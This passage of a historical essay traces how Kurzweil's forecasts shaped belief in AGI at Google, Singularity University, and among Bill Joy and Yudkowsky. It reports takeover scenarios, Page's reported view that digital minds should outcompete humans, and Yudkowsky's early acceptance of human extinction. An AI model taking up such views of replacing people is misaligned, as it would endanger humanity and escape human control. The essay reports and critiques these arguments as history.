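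Page's remarks to students and interviewers suggest that by 2002 he thought AGI was possible, thought it mattered more than anything else Google might build, and had made it the company's distant goal. Founders can make grand claims to such audiences without committing to anything, but these remarks are better evidence than anything Page might recall today, because he made them at least ten years before he hired Kurzweil and long before it was fashionable for a technology company to talk about AGI. The belief he could most easily have taken from Kurzweil is therefore the date when AGI would arrive.

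Kurzweil had plenty of opportunity to influence Page's view of when AGI would arrive. The two men knew each other by early 2009 at the latest, when they had already worked together on a study of solar power. If Kurzweil talked to Page about AGI for years, he must have mentioned his forecast of 2029. Those conversations may have moved Page from "nowhere near" to something sooner, and could have made him more willing to spend. Nobody can tell without dated forecasts from Page from before and after they met.

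### Google Brain and DeepMind

Google did much more for AGI through two other decisions. In 2011 it started Google Brain, a project to train very large neural networks on its own computers, and in January 2014 it bought DeepMind.

Google Brain was producing results before Kurzweil met Page to discuss the book. In June 2012 a team led by Andrew Ng of Stanford and Jeff Dean of Google showed a network with more than a billion connections, trained on 16,000 processors using 10 million images from YouTube videos. Nobody had labelled the objects in the images, but one of the network's simulated neurons came to respond to cats. The network sorted pictures into 22,000 categories with 16% accuracy, 70% better than earlier methods, which implies that those methods achieved a little over 9%. In July, Google began using deep learning for speech recognition on Android phones, and errors fell by up to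 a quarter.

MIT Technology Review opens its account of these events with Kurzweil's hiring but credits Ng, Dean and their team with the network. It also reports that Google's progress in deep learning helped attract Kurzweil to the company. Page had known Kurzweil for some time by 2011 and may have been more willing to pay for Google Brain because of him, but nobody involved is known to have said so.

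DeepMind is a harder case because Kurzweil had worked at Google for a year by then and could have advised Page to buy it. Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), reports that Elon Musk, an investor in DeepMind, boasted about it to Page, and that this may have prompted Google's interest. DeepMind was short of money, and Peter Thiel, its first big backer, had declined to invest further. Hassabis disliked raising funds and was not eager to join Google either, but he wanted to get back to the science.

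Facebook and Musk also tried to buy DeepMind. Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down after a conversation in which Zuckerberg seemed to find AI no more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. It is less clear why Musk failed, though Google could credibly promise all the computing DeepMind needed, and Musk might have struggled to pay for it without Thiel. Google had won Kurzweil over with the same promise eighteen months earlier.

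Zuckerberg had as much access to Kurzweil's books as Page did, and at least as much money to spend. Hassabis thought Page stood out because he already believed AI mattered most, as he had been saying since 2000. No known account credits Kurzweil with Google's purchase of DeepMind. He does have an indirect claim to credit, because the purchase brought in Shane Legg, who says he formed his forecast of AGI after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. If Kurzweil's books shaped Google's work on AGI, they probably did so more through Legg than through Page.

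### Page's quarrel with Musk

Musk and Page were once such close friends that Musk would email to ask if he could stay the night. They fell out over AI, and the story of their argument is the main evidence for what Page thinks should happen after AGI arrives.

According to Fortune (2023), Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk places the argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Musk said that without safeguards AI might replace humans altogether. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* reports that Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people and accused Musk of being a "specist", someone biased in favour of his own species. Musk replied that he was in favour of humanity.

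The *New York Times* gave a different account that December. As summarized by Business Insider (2023), it said the party was a three-day celebration of Musk's 44th birthday in 2015, arranged by his then wife, Talulah Riley, at a Napa Valley resort. Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources, with the best one winning. When Musk objected that this would be the end of humanity, Page called him a "specieist", an insult Musk later described as the last straw.

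The two men clashed about AI more than once, so both dates could be right. If the argument took place in 2013, it came before the sale of DeepMind and may help explain why Musk tried to stop Google from buying it. If it took place in 2015, it came in the same year that Musk helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Fortune dates the real break to when Musk hired Sutskever away from Google for OpenAI.

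Isaacson relied on Musk's own account, which flatters Musk by presenting his rivalry with Google as a defence of the human race. Page doesn't give his own version in any of these reports. A better witness is the physicist Max Tegmark, who recalls in *Life 3.0*, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, that Page argued passionately that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that people should let digital minds loose and allow the best minds to win. Slashdot dates the conversation to 2017, but the book came out that year, and Tegmark was probably recalling an earlier conversation. Tegmark wasn't neutral, because Musk had given millions to the institute Tegmark co-founded to reduce such risks. But he published his account six years before Isaacson did, and it agrees with Musk's on the essential point. Page very probably did say something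 of the kind, although an argument at a party is weak evidence of his considered opinion.

Kurzweil shares part of this view. He also expects people to merge with machines, and his six epochs are a story of cosmic evolution. But he doesn't expect a contest that people might lose. "Ultimately we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain," he said at the Subsense event, according to Oreskovic. Page's insult makes sense only if digital minds are a separate species that people could be prejudiced against, whereas Kurzweil expects the machines to become part of us.

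However, one of Kurzweil's arguments could lead to Page's position. In remarks Fortune published in November 2026, he said that AI "did not come from Mars" and that making it was a way for humans to expand who they are. If a machine counts as an extension of humanity because humans made it, then so does a machine that has outlived every human. Someone who accepted this could conclude that nothing of value would be lost if digital life replaced people. But Kurzweil himself plainly cares a great deal about which individuals survive. He has spent decades trying to live long enough to be part of this expansion of humanity, and he hopes to bring back his father.

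Page could also have found his view elsewhere. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec had described intelligent robots as humanity's children and heirs, and he was much more relaxed than Kurzweil about their taking over. The part of Page's view that shocked Musk most also sounds the least like Kurzweil. Even a perfect record of what Page told Musk would therefore not show that Page got his view from Kurzweil.

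### Does patronage show influence?

Page supported the movement around Kurzweil as well as Kurzweil himself. Google was a founding sponsor of Singularity University, and Page spoke there, as Time reported. He clearly liked these people and wanted them to succeed, but he would have supported them whether Kurzweil had persuaded him or merely shared his interests.

The hiring is only weak evidence that Kurzweil was the main source of Page's belief in AGI, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that, before considering the job offer, there was a 30% chance that he was the main source. Suppose also that Page would have offered him a job with a probability of 60% if Kurzweil had converted him, and 50% if Page had believed in AGI all along. The offer then raises the odds by a factor of 1.2, from 3 to 7 to 3.6 to 7, which is a probability of about 34%. Page's statements from 2000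 and 2002 should lower the probability by much more than the offer raises it, because he already wanted to build AI then, as we would expect if Kurzweil was not the main source.

A change in what Google did after 2012 would be better evidence. If Page had read *How to Create a Mind* and then moved the company's researchers from deep learning to reverse-engineering the neocortex, the book's influence would be hard to deny. Google instead kept Google Brain, and in March 2013 it bought a start-up that Geoffrey Hinton had co-founded. It bought DeepMind the following January. Kurzweil changed his plans, giving up the company he had wanted to found, taking a job for the first time in his life and working on Google's search problem with Google's tools.

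## What Singularity University taught and to whom

Singularity University gave AGI very little time on its timetable, even though its chancellor, Kurzweil, had published a date for human-level AI. The school also had money from Google and well-known lecturers. If the movement spread belief in AGI by teaching it, its converts should be easiest to find there.

### Diamandis and his backers

The idea for the school came from Peter Diamandis, who went to medical school to please his mother but wanted to go into space. In 1987 he and two friends founded the International Space University, which taught an intensive summer course on all aspects of space, and in 2004 his X Prize Foundation paid $10 million to a team that had sent up a private spacecraft. According to Popular Science's *Greetings From Future Camp* (2009), he read *The Singularity Is Near* and passed it to Bob Richards, one of the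 two friends. They considered adding Kurzweil's ideas to the space course, then decided there was enough material for a separate university. Diamandis took the plan to Kurzweil in late 2007.

Diamandis, a technology founder, changed his working life because of one of Kurzweil's books, but Richards noticed that he "changed his behavior and his diet and started taking the supplements". At a school lunch in 2010, Diamandis announced that he aimed to live 700 years, and when the students chuckled, he told them he was serious. He may also have accepted Kurzweil's date for AGI, but he acted most visibly on a belief about ageing.

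The founders held their first conference on 20 September 2008 at NASA's Ames Research Center in Mountain View, which then leased them space. NASA (2009) first named the centre's director, Pete Worden, as one of the founders, but later clarified that he had only hosted the conference and that no Ames employee had a financial interest in the school. Kurzweil announced the school at the TED conference in February 2009, and the first students arrived in June.

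Ashlee Vance reported in *Merely Human?*, a June 2010 *New York Times* article, that Larry Page had helped set up the school and that Google had given it more than $250,000. That was about a hundred-thousandth of Google's 2009 revenue, so it is little evidence of how firmly anyone at Google believed in the school's ideas. Some of Google's earliest employees gave $100,000 each of their own money, which is better evidence of belief.

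One of these donors, Keith Kleiner, had left Google wealthy in 2005 and read *The Singularity Is Near* while deciding what to do next. He also founded a website, Singularity Hub, to report on new technology. He told Vance that Kurzweil had taught him to "wake up" because computing would not only get faster but also "permeate every industry". Kleiner plainly acted on what he had read, as premise 5 requires, but he could believe that computers would transform every industry without expecting them to think.

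### The two programs

The graduate program cost $25,000 and lasted nine weeks in its first summer and ten in its second. It had no tests or papers. About two dozen of the first 40 students had scholarships. Vance reports more than 1,600 applicants for those 40 places, and 1,200 for the 80 places in 2010. Popular Science reports 1,200 for the first year, so somebody may have mixed up the two years. By either figure, the school turned away about 97% of applicants in 2009.

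Executives could take a nine-day course for $15,000. About 30 people, almost all of them men, came in the spring of 2010. They exercised at dawn, had classes until about nine in the evening and talked over wine and popcorn until midnight. A former Google chef cooked them meals that the school billed as life-extending. One evening Sergey Brin joined them remotely, steering a wheeled robot with his face on its screen from group to group to chat about Google and other subjects.

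### How much of the course was about AGI

One of the graduate program's ten tracks covered AI and robotics. The others covered forecasting, law and ethics, entrepreneurship, computer networks, biotechnology, nanotechnology, medicine, energy, and space. *High Advance Technology II* (2012), a blog post that reproduces some of the 2009 course descriptions, divides the AI and robotics track into five topics. Three cover the basics of intelligent machines, robot hardware and navigation, and applications in homes, hospitals and elsewhere. Another, on AI technology, covers planning, logic and machine learning, and ends with AGI. The fifth, on future directions, covers runaway AI, when computers might match the brain, and whether they will become conscious.

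We can roughly estimate the time spent on AGI from these descriptions if we assume that every track got equal time, that the five topics in the AI track did too, and that AGI took up all of the fifth topic and half of the one on AI technology. The nine weeks were divided into thirds: lectures on every subject, then work in particular tracks, then a team project that was in effect a business plan.

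| Subject | Share of lectures and tracks | Share of the nine weeks |
|---|---|---|
| New ventures | 10% | 40% |
| Biotechnology and medicine | 20% | 13% |
| Energy and the environment | 10% | 7% |
| Robotics and ordinary AI | 7% | 5% |
| AGI | 3% | 2% |
| Everything else | 50% | 33% |

Lectures ran for ten hours a day. At that rate, three five-day weeks would include 150 hours of lectures, four and a half of them on AGI.

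That is probably too low, because AGI also came up elsewhere. In a forecasting workshop, the hedge-fund manager Melanie Swan told ten students that a full simulation of the human brain should be possible by 2018, and they nodded and went on typing. If half of the forecasting track was like this, AGI's share of the lectures and tracks rises to 8%. AI as a whole had a similar share of the staff. *Singularity University?* (2009), another blog post that copied material from the school's website, names about 85 faculty and advisers, seven of them in the AI and robotics track. The executive course gave AI somewhat more weight. The Kurzweil Library's *Singularity University Executive 9-Day Program* lists AI and robotics together as one of six topics.

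The team project had even less to do with AGI. Each group had to propose something that it could start almost immediately and that could improve a billion lives within ten years. Kurzweil's predicted date for human-level AI was twenty years away, so even a student who accepted everything in *The Singularity Is Near* had to base the project on technology that already existed.

The little that the school taught about AGI drew partly on the people who worried about it. The AI track's description includes "friendly vs. unfriendly AI", the Singularity Institute's framing of the problem. Ben Goertzel, then the institute's director of research, advised the track, as did Peter Norvig of Google and Sebastian Thrun of Stanford. A student who came to believe in AGI on this track could have got the belief from Kurzweil, from the institute or from two of the best-known AI researchers in California, so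 premise 4 would be very hard to establish even in that student's case.

*On the exponential curve inside Singularity University* (2013), a *Wired* article, reports that the school doesn't teach the singularity. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2015), the blogger Nikola Danaylov, who writes as Socrates, compared this to chocolate fudge that isn't about chocolate. He reported that Salim Ismail, the school's first executive director, often said in his talks that the school was not really about the singularity. Ismail had not read any of Kurzweil's books when he ran the first summer program.

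### What the executives came for

Vance found that most of the executives on the spring 2010 course cared less about living forever than about their next business venture or where to invest. Robin Tedder, a Scottish baron with a vineyard in Australia, had read about the course in an investment newsletter and paid because he didn't think it was a hoax. He saw networking as its main benefit. Guy Fraker of the insurer State Farm wanted to know which technologies might prevent catastrophes, and was confident that people would one day steer hurricanes away from cities.

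The finding is about immortality, though, and someone with no wish to live to 700 may still expect AGI. It does suggest that most of these executives had not come as followers of Kurzweil. That makes them better evidence of whether the school changed minds, because it can't have persuaded people who already believed in the singularity. Tedder told Vance he was considering ventures with his classmates. If he had put his fortune into thinking machines, the course would have been an obvious explanation.

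AI had become more prominent by the time a reporter attended a later course for The Daily Beast's *Singularity University, the Harvard of Silicon Valley*. Diamandis told 98 executives, who had paid $14,000 each, that AI would soon outdo the best human doctors. He went on to law, finance, academia and engineering, and concluded, "Everyone's core business will eventually go to zero." A machine that did all this would be close to AGI, so the executives encountered a version of the belief in human-level AI, as premise 2 requires. When they asked how people could stay relevant, Diamandis advised them to bring in half a dozen 23-year-olds. That is reasonable advice for coping with a new technology, but it would not keep people relevant if a machine could do practically any cognitive task.

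### What became of the students

Getaround, the best-known company from the first summer, rents out private cars. Its founding team spent a weekend writing an iPhone app that could find, unlock and start a car whose owner wasn't using it, and soon raised $250,000. One member of the team had come to the school as an AI entrepreneur. Another team planned to print houses out of concrete, and a third worked on using smartphones for disaster response. Popular Science found that the students were much more interested in starting businesses than in discussing the computers of 2045.

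Yonatan Adiri, who also worked on the car-sharing idea, is a better test of Kurzweil's influence than most readers because he hadn't chosen the book himself. He was an adviser to Israel's president, Shimon Peres, who gave it to him. Adiri concluded from it that everything is changing fast and that the people best able to grasp new technology will thrive. He expected each of his classmates to have a "Singularity moment" within three to five years, but he used Kurzweil's word to mean a chance to affect a large number of people, without any reference to machines.

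David Dalrymple was about to start the 2010 program when Vance wrote about him. He was 18 and already working on a doctorate at MIT. At the age of eight, he had met Kurzweil at a White House dinner and accepted him as a mentor. He hoped to found a research institute for AI, medicine, space systems and energy, a range of subjects similar to the school's own. Dalrymple later worked on AI safety and led a program on it at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Kurzweil may well have shaped his interest in AI, but he had been Dalrymple's mentor for ten years before the school could have had any influence, and the dangers of advanced AI were not Kurzweil's main theme.

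Tasha McCauley, from the 2009 class, came closest to the leadership of a major AI laboratory. She started a robotics company at the NASA site with Marco Mascorro and Dan Barry, a former astronaut who taught at the school, according to Coursalytics' *Marco Mascorro*. The school therefore probably led her to the company. She later joined OpenAI's board and was one of the four directors who voted to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. It is much less clear that the school led her to OpenAI, which was founded six years after her course.

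None of the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic is on the list of the first class, and none is known to have studied there later. The school took only 40 to 80 graduate students a year, so it could easily have missed every future founder of an AI laboratory even if it was very good at persuading the students it had. The founders' absence shows only that they did not need the school. Legg, for example, had been forecasting AGI for about a decade when it opened.

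### From nonprofit to executive education

The school began as a nonprofit and in 2012 and 2013 became a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It also bought the Singularity Summit from the institute and later held its own summits in cities such as Sydney and Madrid. The executive courses grew from 30 people in the spring of 2010, who would have paid $450,000 in total at full price, to the 98 in Diamandis's later audience, who paid about $1.4 million for a week. Danaylov complained that the school charged companies up to half a million dollars for a single event while keeping hundreds of lecture videos to itself.

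In February 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* published an investigation of the school's finances and conduct. Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits* lists the loss of an annual Google grant and allegations of sexual assault, embezzlement and discrimination. In *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article*, the chief executive, Rob Nail (2018), replied that many of the accusations concerned the earlier nonprofit and people who had since left. He agreed that the graduate program had stopped and that Google had cut its funding, but said Google did so because the school had already decided to suspend and redesign the program. He gave the same reason for the loss of 14 staff jobs.

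New investors put in $32 million that year, but in November 2019 Nail left and the company announced more job cuts. It also moved out of the NASA site. *MIT Technology Review* reported that in early 2021 Diamandis hosted a mostly maskless conference in Santa Monica, in breach of a stay-at-home order, and that Covid-19 spread among the guests.

The company still sells courses to executives. Its president since 2023 came from its lead investor, WestRiver Group, according to Singularity University's *Aaron Vaccaro*. In April 2026 the company offered a five-day program in Mountain View, which it said was meant "to inspire radically new ways of thinking" in people who start companies or reshape them.

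### Exponential technology and belief in AGI

Singularity University taught all its students the hardware half of Kurzweil's case for AGI. In 2009, every team's final presentation included the exponential curve, even the one about 3D-printing houses. Only one of the ten tracks covered the software half, and only for a few hours. Someone who learned only the hardware half would correctly expect cheaper sensors, genome sequencing and solar panels, but would have no particular reason to expect AGI.

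The school may still have made it easier to raise money for AGI. An investor who had heard Diamandis or Kurzweil predict it in a NASA building, alongside a Nobel laureate and several Google engineers, would be less likely to dismiss a founder who proposed to build it. This could have mattered in the 2010s, when AI companies were raising money from people who could not judge the research. But no investor in a leading AI laboratory is known to have cited the course as a reason for investing.

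The school could have measured its own influence by comparing its students with the applicants it rejected. In 2009 it took 40 people and turned away more than a thousand, many of whom must have been nearly as good. Both groups had chosen to apply to a school named after the singularity, so they probably started with similar beliefs. A few years later, the school could have asked the students and the best of the rejected applicants when they expected AGI and whether they had put any money or work into it. The answers would have helped a lot in separating what the school taught from what its applicants already thought.

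## How hope and fear about the singularity divided

Premise 4 holds that technology founders and investors encountered Kurzweil's case for AGI without help from AI-risk organizations. The premise means little if the hopeful and worried ideas about AI can't be told apart, and Singularity University mixed both in one course. In 2000 the two were closely linked. Bill Joy wrote "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us," the most famous warning about intelligent machines, after Kurzweil's ideas alarmed him.

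### Bill Joy's warning

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had helped create the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired*, Joy (2000) traced his unease to meeting Kurzweil in a hotel bar in autumn 1998, after both had just spoken at a technology conference. Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or merge with them, and Searle was answering that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always regarded sentient robots as science fiction and was taken aback to hear a strong case for them from an inventor he respected. Kurzweil gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* to read before it came out.

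Joy felt sure that the book understated the dangers. He was most troubled by a passage that Kurzweil had reprinted from another writer. It describes two possible outcomes if machines learn to do everything better than people. If the machines make the decisions, people will come to depend on the better results until switching the machines off would amount to suicide. If people keep control, a tiny elite will run the large systems and have no further use for everyone else. Readers of the book learn only on the next page that the passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter. Joy thought Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

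Joy is better evidence of Kurzweil's influence than most founders, because he wrote about eighteen months after the conversation, when having foreseen AGI earned little credit, and he described what he had believed before it. In all his years of designing software and chips, thinking machines had seemed very far off. He had also expected Moore's law to run out around 2010, until the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him in the summer of 1999 that circuits built from single molecules had become practical. Joy now expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030, which is twenty doublings in thirty years, and thought they might make an intelligent robot possible by then. Kurzweil therefore contributed to Joy's belief about the date, but Joy also needed Hasslacher's news about the hardware. No AI-risk organization played a part, since the Singularity Institute did not exist until three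 months after the essay appeared.

It is less clear that Joy acted on the belief, as premise 5 requires. He raised the subject at two Aspen Institute events and asked the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to take it up. But he kept working on reliable software and said only that he could imagine a day when he would be morally obliged to stop.

Joy's proposal was also the opposite of what Kurzweil wanted. He called for "relinquishment", or giving up research into technologies that are too dangerous, as the United States had given up developing biological weapons. He feared robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines because they could copy themselves and because a small group with the right knowledge could make them without rare materials or large factories.

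Joy flew to Los Angeles to ask Danny Hillis, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Corporation, about Kurzweil's prediction that humans would merge with robots. Hillis, who didn't dispute the forecast, said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Joy, Hillis and Kurzweil expected much the same machines but felt differently about them, so someone who came to believe in AGI through Kurzweil's 1999 book could end up either hopeful or afraid.

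### The Stanford symposium

On 1 April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter brought Joy and Kurzweil together at Stanford to debate whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, an attendee's report, lists six other speakers: Hans Moravec, the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, the astronomer Frank Drake, Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, and John Holland and John Koza, who both worked on programs that evolve. Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* called the event the best debate on machine intelligence in academia for years.

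In organism.earth's transcript *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, Moravec recalls early robot vehicles steered by a couple of vacuum tubes, and 1980s models that found their way by markers on the walls. The later ones needed a specialist to install them, and hardly anyone bought them. In The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, Kelly examines the question one word at a time, beginning with "2100". He counts 25 years to a generation, so the date was only four generations away.

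Kurzweil has often told interviewers that AI experts gathered at a Stanford conference in this period because his forecast had alarmed people, and that most of them agreed machines would match humans but expected it to take about a century. The symposium only loosely matches this account. Half of the eight speakers were not AI researchers, and two of the four who were, Kurzweil and Moravec, had published much earlier dates. Hofstadter admitted stacking the panel, and he invited nobody who thought that intelligence requires a biological brain. The figure of a century may come from the symposium's title, since anyone who answered yes was agreeing to 2100, whatever date they had in mind. No count of the forecasts made that day is known.

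Kurzweil may still remember the general mood correctly. If he does, experts already expected AGI within a century, so he could have changed their minds only about when it would arrive.

Some experts rejected the whole discussion. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* describes another debate, where Raj Reddy, the founder of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, said that none of the predictions of Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true. He could not see society spending billions of dollars on robots that exceed human abilities. Gelernter, another speaker, believed no computer would think until somebody worked out how to make it hallucinate. Reddy was badly wrong about the money because he treated investment as fixed by what society wanted, when a belief in AGI among a few rich people could change how much they invested.

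### Kurzweil on the dangers

Joy quotes Kurzweil as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", with the caveat that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Kurzweil thus recognized the danger, and he disagreed with Joy mainly about the remedy. Kurzweil (2000) replied that October in *Promise and Peril*, arguing that the technologies were inevitable and calling for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

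Kurzweil expanded the reply into a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* on the promise and peril of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, under which he included AI. He argued that a broad ban would deprive people of the cures they were waiting for, require a totalitarian state to enforce, and drive the work underground to the least responsible researchers. He accepted narrow bans, for example on molecular machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He wanted much more money spent on defences against the remaining dangers, and cited computer viruses as an encouraging precedent because the people who fight them had mostly kept up. He and Joy held similar views on some cases. In October 2005 they co-wrote a *New York Times* article protesting against the publication of the full genome of the 1918 flu virus.

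Kurzweil had much less to offer against hostile AI. He conceded that no purely technical defence would work, since a greater intelligence would find a way around anything a lesser one devised. He relied instead on AI growing gradually out of many competing projects, each of which had to satisfy a market, and on people taking it into their own bodies and brains. He wrote that "it will reflect our values because it will be us". The market argument is weak. Customers can reject a product that serves them badly, but their approval is little evidence of how a machine will behave once it no longer depends on customers. The second argument requires people to merge with AI before it surpasses them.

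The same chapter discusses Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI, AI designed to keep aims that are good for people. This complicates premise 4, because founders who read the chapter came across the institute's main idea in Kurzweil's own book. But a few paragraphs in such a long book probably did little to convince anyone that AGI was coming.

### Yudkowsky's years of enthusiasm

Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, was at first a more impatient enthusiast than Kurzweil. In November 1996, when he was 17, he put an essay called *Staring into the Singularity* online. He announced it in a message, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), where he said the essay included an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

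Yudkowsky opens the essay with a calculation, quoted by the blogger Papworth, that combines the speed of current computers, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power to get a date of 2021. He adds that he would personally like to do it sooner. The method is very close to Kurzweil's, but Moravec had published similar estimates in 1988, so Yudkowsky need not have taken it from Kurzweil.

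Yudkowsky gave the credit to Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled reading, in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names*, a sentence about the point at which the world passes beyond human understanding. He thought first that Vinge was right and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. He had grown up on Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a book about the wilder transhumanists, and *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008) lists the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle among his childhood influences. Yudkowsky did most to start the worried side of this history, but he owed his belief in AGI to the same sources as many of the hopeful, and apparently not to Kurzweil.

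By the time of his 1998 message, Yudkowsky had already stopped assuming that superintelligent machines would spare us. He accepted that they might take people apart for spare atoms and that the only reward for his work might be a painful death for the whole human race. But he still wanted the singularity, and said his dedication would hardly change if the chance of a good outcome for people were anywhere between 0% and 90%. He reasoned that humanity would die out eventually and might as well die giving birth to something greater.

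He had an argument for this, which he later reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Suppose there is a probability p that life has a meaning. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, so the expected value of any action is

p × (its value if life has a meaning) + (1 − p) × 0

The second term is always zero, so whatever p is, the best action is the one that is best if life has a meaning. People had failed for thousands of years to discover that meaning, so they should build a superintelligence to find out. If the superintelligence then wiped out humanity, that must have been the right thing to do.

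A mind that works out what is right will not necessarily do it. Nick Bostrom pointed this out on the Extropians' list in December 1998, in a message that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted and answered. Bostrom noted that some very intelligent people are very wicked, and wanted designers to give superintelligent machines strong moral drives and a high regard for human survival. Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that a machine with a clumsy definition of "human" might keep people alive for ever and forbid them to relieve their boredom, so he wanted it to look for correct answers instead of following anyone's list of values. He estimated a 1% chance that built-in constraints would lead to paradise where the alternative was extermination.

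Two transhumanists who both expected superintelligence had this exchange nineteen months before the institute existed. Neither had learned about superintelligence from an organization devoted to AI risk, and the first people to work out why AGI might be dangerous were trying to decide how to build it.

### From building AI to Friendly AI

Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity*, first published on 1 January 2000, proposed an institute that would fund the creation of AI. The plan was to finish by 2010, preferably by 2005, before somebody could use nanotechnology to destroy the world. Programmers around the world would help write a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than people but able to redesign itself. Yudkowsky wanted "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley" and hoped that the valley's millionaires would become the main source of money. The institute began with this plan to make technology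 founders want AGI, and later did more than any other organization to warn them about it.

Yudkowsky founded the institute that July with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated purpose until 2006 was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The word "Friendly" became more important over time. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked whether a mind at or above the human level would benefit the world, and set out to design one that would.

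Even then, Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to be dangerous. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, also on Read the Sequences, he recalls that he adopted Friendly AI as a contingency plan in case life turned out to be meaningless. He kept the rest of his strategy and planned to start writing code as soon as the institute had enough money. He also kept repeating the usual arguments against relinquishment, which put him on Kurzweil's side against Joy in 2001.

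Eliezer Yudkowsky changed his mind completely in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls looking back at his 1997 proposals and realizing that, so far as they made sense at all, they would have killed everyone. "In that moment of realization, my childhood technophilia finally broke," he writes. He decided that he did not know how to build a safe AI and must not start coding until he did, which was embarrassing to admit in a field where people expected one another to have a project under way.

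Both accounts date from 2008 and simplify what happened. Yudkowsky remembers assuming that progress towards superintelligence was good "without a hint of danger", but he discussed human extinction at length in his 1998 messages. He saw the danger to people but did not count it as a reason to stop. The messages still confirm the larger story, because they show that he clearly did not oppose building AI.

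In the comments on the 2008 essay, Shane Legg called the new strategy risky. He thought that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who insisted on solving friendliness first would probably lose the race. He also thought that people working on safety without a concrete design would miss important things. Two years later Legg co-founded DeepMind. He and Yudkowsky agreed that AGI was coming and was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether to start building it.

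### Smooth curves and sudden jumps

By 2007, when Yudkowsky sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools, his views and Kurzweil's were incompatible. Kurzweil expected progress to stay on a smooth curve, but Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI to depart from it.

The opening of *Staring into the Singularity* illustrates the difference simply. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that human-level AI takes over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AI then thinks twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years.

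| Doublings after human-level AI | If each takes two years | If AI does the research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 years | 3 years |
| 5 | 10 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 | 20 years | just under 4 years |

The tenth doubling takes less than a day and a half. The real figures would be less dramatic, because physical limits would intervene at some point and a chip factory does not run faster when its designers think faster.

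Yudkowsky later dropped the hardware schedule. He says on his website that the kind of singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", and the 2007 essay compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to k more of similar size, the total, including the first, is 1 + k + k² + …. At k = 0.9 the total is 10, and at k = 0.99 it is 100. If k is above 1, the process continues until it reaches a physical limit. A small change in k therefore makes an enormous difference, which can't be predicted from past computer prices. But nobody has measured k, and it could fall as the easy improvements run out.

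Kurzweil had agreed in 2005 that AI could improve itself, but he thought it would take time, which is why he put sixteen years between human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He pointed out that the world already had billions of human-level intelligences. A hundred people picked from a shopping mall would not get far if asked to improve the human mind, and thinking faster would not help them much. This is a good reply to anyone who expects an intelligence explosion as soon as a machine reaches the average human level. The argument is weaker for a machine that matches the best computer scientists, because its owner could run thousands of copies.

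The schools are not perfectly separate. A commenter on the LessWrong post *FAI FAQ draft* noted that Kurzweil's book overlaps with Vinge's claim that the future becomes hard to foresee. The three-schools essay also doesn't address whether things will turn out well, which most people would think is what divides Kurzweil from Yudkowsky. Someone could expect both a sudden jump and paradise, as Yudkowsky did in 1996.

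In a later Scientific American interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he explained how his views differed from Kurzweil's. He said that AI was a software problem and that Moore's law could not predict when it would arrive. He doubted that the first superhuman minds would come from people merging with machines, or that their algorithms would come from neuroscience. He also denied that outcomes were good by default. He said people could make them good, but only through hard work that the most important companies and governments might have little incentive to do.

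The two disagreements are connected. Kurzweil expects AI to share our values because people will merge with it, and on his schedule they have sixteen years to do so. If the jump takes a week, they will have no time to merge and no chance to correct a mistake. But progress could be as smooth as Kurzweil predicts and still end badly. In the passage that frightened Joy, people hand over control a little at a time because each step is convenient.

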